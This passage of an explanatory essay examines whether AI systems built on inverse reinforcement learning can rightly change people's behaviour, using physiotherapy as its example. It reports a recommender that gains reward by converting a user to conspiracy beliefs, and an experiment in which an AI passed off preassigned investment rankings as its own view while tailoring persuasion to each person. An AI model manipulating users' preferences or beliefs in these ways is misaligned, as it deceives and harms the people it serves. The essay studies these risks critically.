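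Among players rated below 2000, the rule did better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), and for the weakest players it beat Stockfish by more than 35 points. Among the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish, although the model had predicted the same 20-point advantage for them. The model therefore picked useful moves for most players, but its predictions of how much they would help were inaccurate. Because the positions were so unusual, these large gains are weak evidence of how much the rule would help in an ordinary game.

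The players never had to decide whether to take the advice, because the move was already on the board. But a patient can reject advice meant to help, just as people ignored the robot's warnings.

### From inference to lasting change

An intervention based on IRL relies on three links. The system has to infer something true about the person, use it to choose a better intervention than it would have chosen otherwise, and produce a change that lasts. The trials tested different parts of this chain:

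| Trial | What the system changed | Source of its model of the person | Compared with help that lacked the model? | Tested people after the help ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward (step goals) | The person's own behaviour | Yes, but only with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps | No |
| Yu and Ho | Reward (points, bonuses) | Assumed | No | No |
| Rucker and colleagues | Reward (points) | None; rewards came from two other players | No | No |
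| Reddy and colleagues | Perception | Behaviour in two tasks, assumed in two | Yes, in the navigation task | No |
| Tabrez and colleagues | Understanding of the task | The person's own behaviour | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Beliefs about a robot arm | Other people's behaviour | No | No |
| Narayanan and colleagues | A single choice | Other people's behaviour | Yes | No |

The step-goal trials combined the first two links in everyday life by fitting a model to each person and using it to choose the goals. The navigation task and the chess study give better evidence that a model of the person helps a system choose better assistance, but they used artificial settings and lasted only minutes at a time. None of the seven studies tested the third link.

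Researchers could test all three together in a physiotherapy trial. They would fit a model to every patient, then randomly assign some patients to the intervention the model recommends and others to one chosen by a simple rule, such as always lowering the burden of the next session. Some months after switching the system off, they would check who was still exercising.

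## When does changing a person's decisions count as correcting them?

A trial showing that an intervention kept patients exercising for years would not show that they had been making a mistake before. Nofshin and colleagues define "maladapted", a word that suggests a mistake, only as having a best policy that does not reach the stated goal. Suppose the effort of a session is worth −20 to a patient and the benefit is worth 16. Skipping is then the better choice even if the patient has accurate beliefs and does not discount the future at all. If this patient has said that they want to recover, they are still maladapted by the definition, although they may just want to avoid the effort more. Calling their decision an error requires another standard, and the available standards differ for beliefs, patience and rewards.

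### What could count as an error

A belief about exercise can be wrong. Cleo, who thinks a session has a 15% chance of working, could learn from recovery statistics that the chance is much higher. The statistics come from other patients, and she may know something about her own shoulder that they leave out. But if they do apply to her, using them to revise her belief would correct it by a standard she presumably shares, since people generally want their beliefs to be true.

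The same standard rules out some interventions that would work. Ana is impatient and values a session at 2 units, less than the 3 units of effort it takes. If the physiotherapist told her that the benefit was 32 units instead of 16, she would value the session at 4 and exercise. The lie would bring her closer to her stated goal, but it would not be a correction, because a change in belief is a correction only if it brings the belief closer to the truth.

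This standard doesn't help in the simulations by Nofshin and colleagues, because the people in them already know how likely exercise is to work for them. Only their rewards or their discount factor γ can be maladapted, and no measurement of the shoulder could show that either is wrong.

A low discount factor γ is hard to call an error. Someone who discounts exponentially at γ = 0.5 is impatient but consistent, and will not regret a choice merely because time has passed. A hyperbolic discounter, however, may buy a gym membership and then skip the gym, against their own earlier judgement. This conflict gives a helper a reason to step in based on the person's own judgement, but it does not establish which of the two judgements is right.

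Impatience can also be a sensible response to circumstances. Suppose a patient's job carries a 20% chance at each step of injuring the shoulder again and ending any future benefit. If their patience alone would give a γ of 0.95, they should act as though it were 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. An observer who left the job out of the model would judge them impatient, and raising their γ would make their decisions worse.

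Someone who dislikes exercise may be making a factual mistake, because people decide based on how unpleasant they expect a session to be. Ben skips exercise sessions because he expects 15 units of discomfort for a benefit he values at 11.7. The physiotherapist could ask him to rate the discomfort again after a session. If he reports 10, his forecast was wrong, and learning this would be enough to change his decision. If he reports 15, his forecast was right, and a gentler session would improve his situation without correcting him. Persuading him to mind the pain less could be dangerous if the pain is a sign of damage.

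### The case for intervening, and its conditions

Nofshin and colleagues justify intervention on the grounds that the person has stated a long-term goal and their own choices are keeping them from reaching it. The person may not know what is holding them back, or may know and still struggle to change it. Nofshin and colleagues cite research that links steep discounting to excessive drinking and badly calibrated rewards to unhealthy eating. On this view, raising someone's γ helps them achieve what they already want, and declining to help would be no more respectful.

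Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most AI systems that deal with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. If so, ignoring influence is not a neutral choice. Influence may be the main reason to build some systems, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots.

Nofshin and colleagues set three conditions for using their method on real people. The people must already have a long-term goal, the system must not change that goal, and it must not manipulate them. The researchers do not define manipulation.

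Whether a system can change someone's rewards without changing their goal depends on what a goal is. Reducing the burden of exercise, as in the simulations, seems acceptable. But Nofshin and colleagues also suggest raising motivation by increasing r_g, the value a person places on reaching the goal. The earlier patient is five steps from recovery, has a γ of 0.5 and values recovery at 10. If the system changed only r_g, it would have to raise it to about 73 to get this patient to start exercising.

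The patient would still want a working shoulder, but they would once have accepted at most 10 units of discomfort for an immediate recovery and would now accept 73. They might also give up work or time with their family for it. If a person's goal includes how much they are willing to sacrifice for it, the system has changed the goal.

### The case against

A stated goal may be poor evidence of what someone wants. Patients may say they want a full recovery because the physiotherapist expects it, or because they do not yet know how much work it involves. Choices can also mislead, since they may reflect temptation or a false belief. When stated goals and choices conflict, someone has to decide which to trust. Behaviour cannot determine the answer, because any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner.

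This lets the observer attribute every missed session to bias and every completed one to what the patient really wants, and so justify almost any change as a correction. A clinic that charges by the session would have a financial reason to see its patients this way. One safeguard is to write down beforehand what would show that a patient does not want recovery enough to do the exercises. If nothing could show this, the judgment that the patient is maladapted depends more on the observer's aims than on the patient.

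Helping someone achieve a goal they sincerely hold can still make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life, which Carroll and colleagues score at −10 units per step. The assistant could make him permanently unhappy while meeting all three of Nofshin and colleagues' conditions, since Derek already has the goal and nobody needs to change it or deceive him. Physiotherapy is an easier case because few people regret recovering from an injury.

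### When a system can change the preferences it serves

Another problem arises when a system is rewarded for satisfying a person whose preferences it can change. Carroll and colleagues model this as a dynamic reward MDP. As in the earlier cooperative game, a parameter θ determines how the person evaluates what happens, but here θ can change. The transition model becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the system's actions can affect both the world and the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions.

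A natural objective is to let the person judge each step as they experience it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})\big]$$

H is the number of steps the system plans for, and θ_t is the person's state of mind at step t. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

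In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual views. Bob rates being shown this material at −100 in his usual state of mind and at 100 as a believer. If the system shows it to him three times in a row and each showing is scored by his rating at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By this measure, converting him is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would have given the same three steps a total of −300, and the converted Bob would give them 300.

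Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can cause a one-way change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

The numbers do not show whether the influence is good. We could replace the conspiracy theories with exercise sessions that a patient hates at first and later values. The ratings could be exactly the same, but most people would approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. They compare eight candidates:

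| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it allows even more influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences and leave the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still reward bad influence |
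| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with their natural development left unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some bad influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | The designer must justify the choice, and the system may still push the person away from it |
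| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow only doing nothing |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

Myopic reward, which shortens a system's planning horizon, prevents some kinds of bad influence and encourages others. A system that does not plan ahead would leave the original Bob alone, but it would also show people clickbait, which they enjoy today and which makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait.

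Behavior Model RL is closest to privileged reward, the category in which Carroll and colleagues also place earlier work on correcting for cognitive biases. It rewards the system when the patient reaches the stated goal, regardless of how the patient feels about it. One advantage is that the system gains nothing by persuading the patient that a stiff shoulder is fine, which might be the best strategy for an app that maximised satisfaction. However, the designers have to defend their choice of standard, and the reward ignores the patient's discomfort.

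### Consent and restraint

Asking for consent is the most obvious safeguard, but people can consent to incompatible things at different times. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant has her permission for both, and consent alone does not determine whether her earlier or later instructions should have authority.

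Consent works better when the person has to renew it. A patient has to cooperate each time they do the imagining exercise, so they can stop whenever they like. The distorted display that helped people land a spacecraft required no further cooperation once they had agreed to take part.

Reversibility helps only if someone will want to reverse the change. Nofshin and colleagues assume that γ returns to its old value after one step, which makes mistakes easy to undo. If the change lasts, the changed person decides whether to keep it, and Bob the believer would choose to remain a believer. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodically asking people for their preferences again, since someone whose preferences the system has already locked in may just confirm them. A fairer check might be to stop the intervention after an agreed period and restart it only if the patient asks.

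Another answer is to interfere as little as possible. Behavior Model RL favors the intervention with the smaller penalty, but that penalty may not reflect how deeply the intervention changes the person. A physiotherapist could instead give the patient information first, then offer an easier session, and only then try to change the patient's γ. Cleo would need only the information, and Ben only the easier session.

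Ana would need a different intervention, though not necessarily a higher γ. Raising her γ to 0.6 would make her exercise but leave her worse off by her old standard, so it fails the ParetoUD test. A payment worth 1.25 units would also make her exercise, and she would gain 0.25 units by the old standard and 1.7 by the new one. The payment passes the test, at least from Ana's point of view, but someone has to keep paying it.

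### Knowing about influence does not stop it

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt that people who notice an attempt to influence them can then resist it. If they could, transparency would be a strong safeguard. In the experiment, 240 US adults with experience of investing each ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with an AI model, and then ranked the companies again.

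The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the person's own view, and presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to details such as their job, age, income and values. Separately, it matched its speaking style to the personality of half the participants. The facts about the companies were the same for everyone.

Among people who heard the personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking on average. Matching the AI's style to each person's personality had no statistically reliable effect. The personal arguments had no detectable effect on how people rated the AI on any of seven measures, including trust, intelligence and whether its advice was right. The result for likeability is less certain than the others, because the data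 are also consistent with a modest drop.

People noticed that the AI was tailoring its advice and influencing them. On a seven-point scale, their ratings rose from 3.39 to 5.57 for how much the advice drew on their personal situation, and from 4.46 to 5.20 for how much the AI had influenced them. The AI also had instructions to remind everyone periodically that the decision was theirs.

The personal arguments probably did not help people find the investment that suited them, because the researchers rotated through all six possible rankings without regard to the person. The AI would have used the same person's job and family to argue for the opposite order.

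However, the personal arguments made no detectable difference to participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company. Participants also had no money at stake and made their second ranking immediately after the conversation. The experiment shows that people can notice influence and still change a stated choice, but not that they would act on that choice. For a physiotherapy app, it suggests that good ratings from patients would be poor evidence that the app had left their decisions alone, so developers would have to measure the decisions directly.

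### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). The ban applies when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
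- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Every successful intervention leads a person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so the ban's other requirements matter more. Giving Cleo accurate evidence makes her better able to decide. An imagining exercise that Ana knowingly does would be hard to call deceptive and is unlikely to harm her significantly. The ban does not cover a system merely because it changes what people want.

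Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Impatience is not on this list, so a company that inferred a customer's low γ and exploited it would not break this rule unless the impatience was due to one of the listed causes.

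The amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, added bans concerning non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. It left the rules on manipulation and vulnerability unchanged.

According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, manipulation can include techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that its users knew what it was doing. Nor does the company have to have intended the harm. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under them.

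Under the recital, the bans should also not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards and the applicable law, for instance on explicit consent. A clinic's physiotherapy app could therefore qualify, but a company selling a similar app outside medical care could not rely on this exception.
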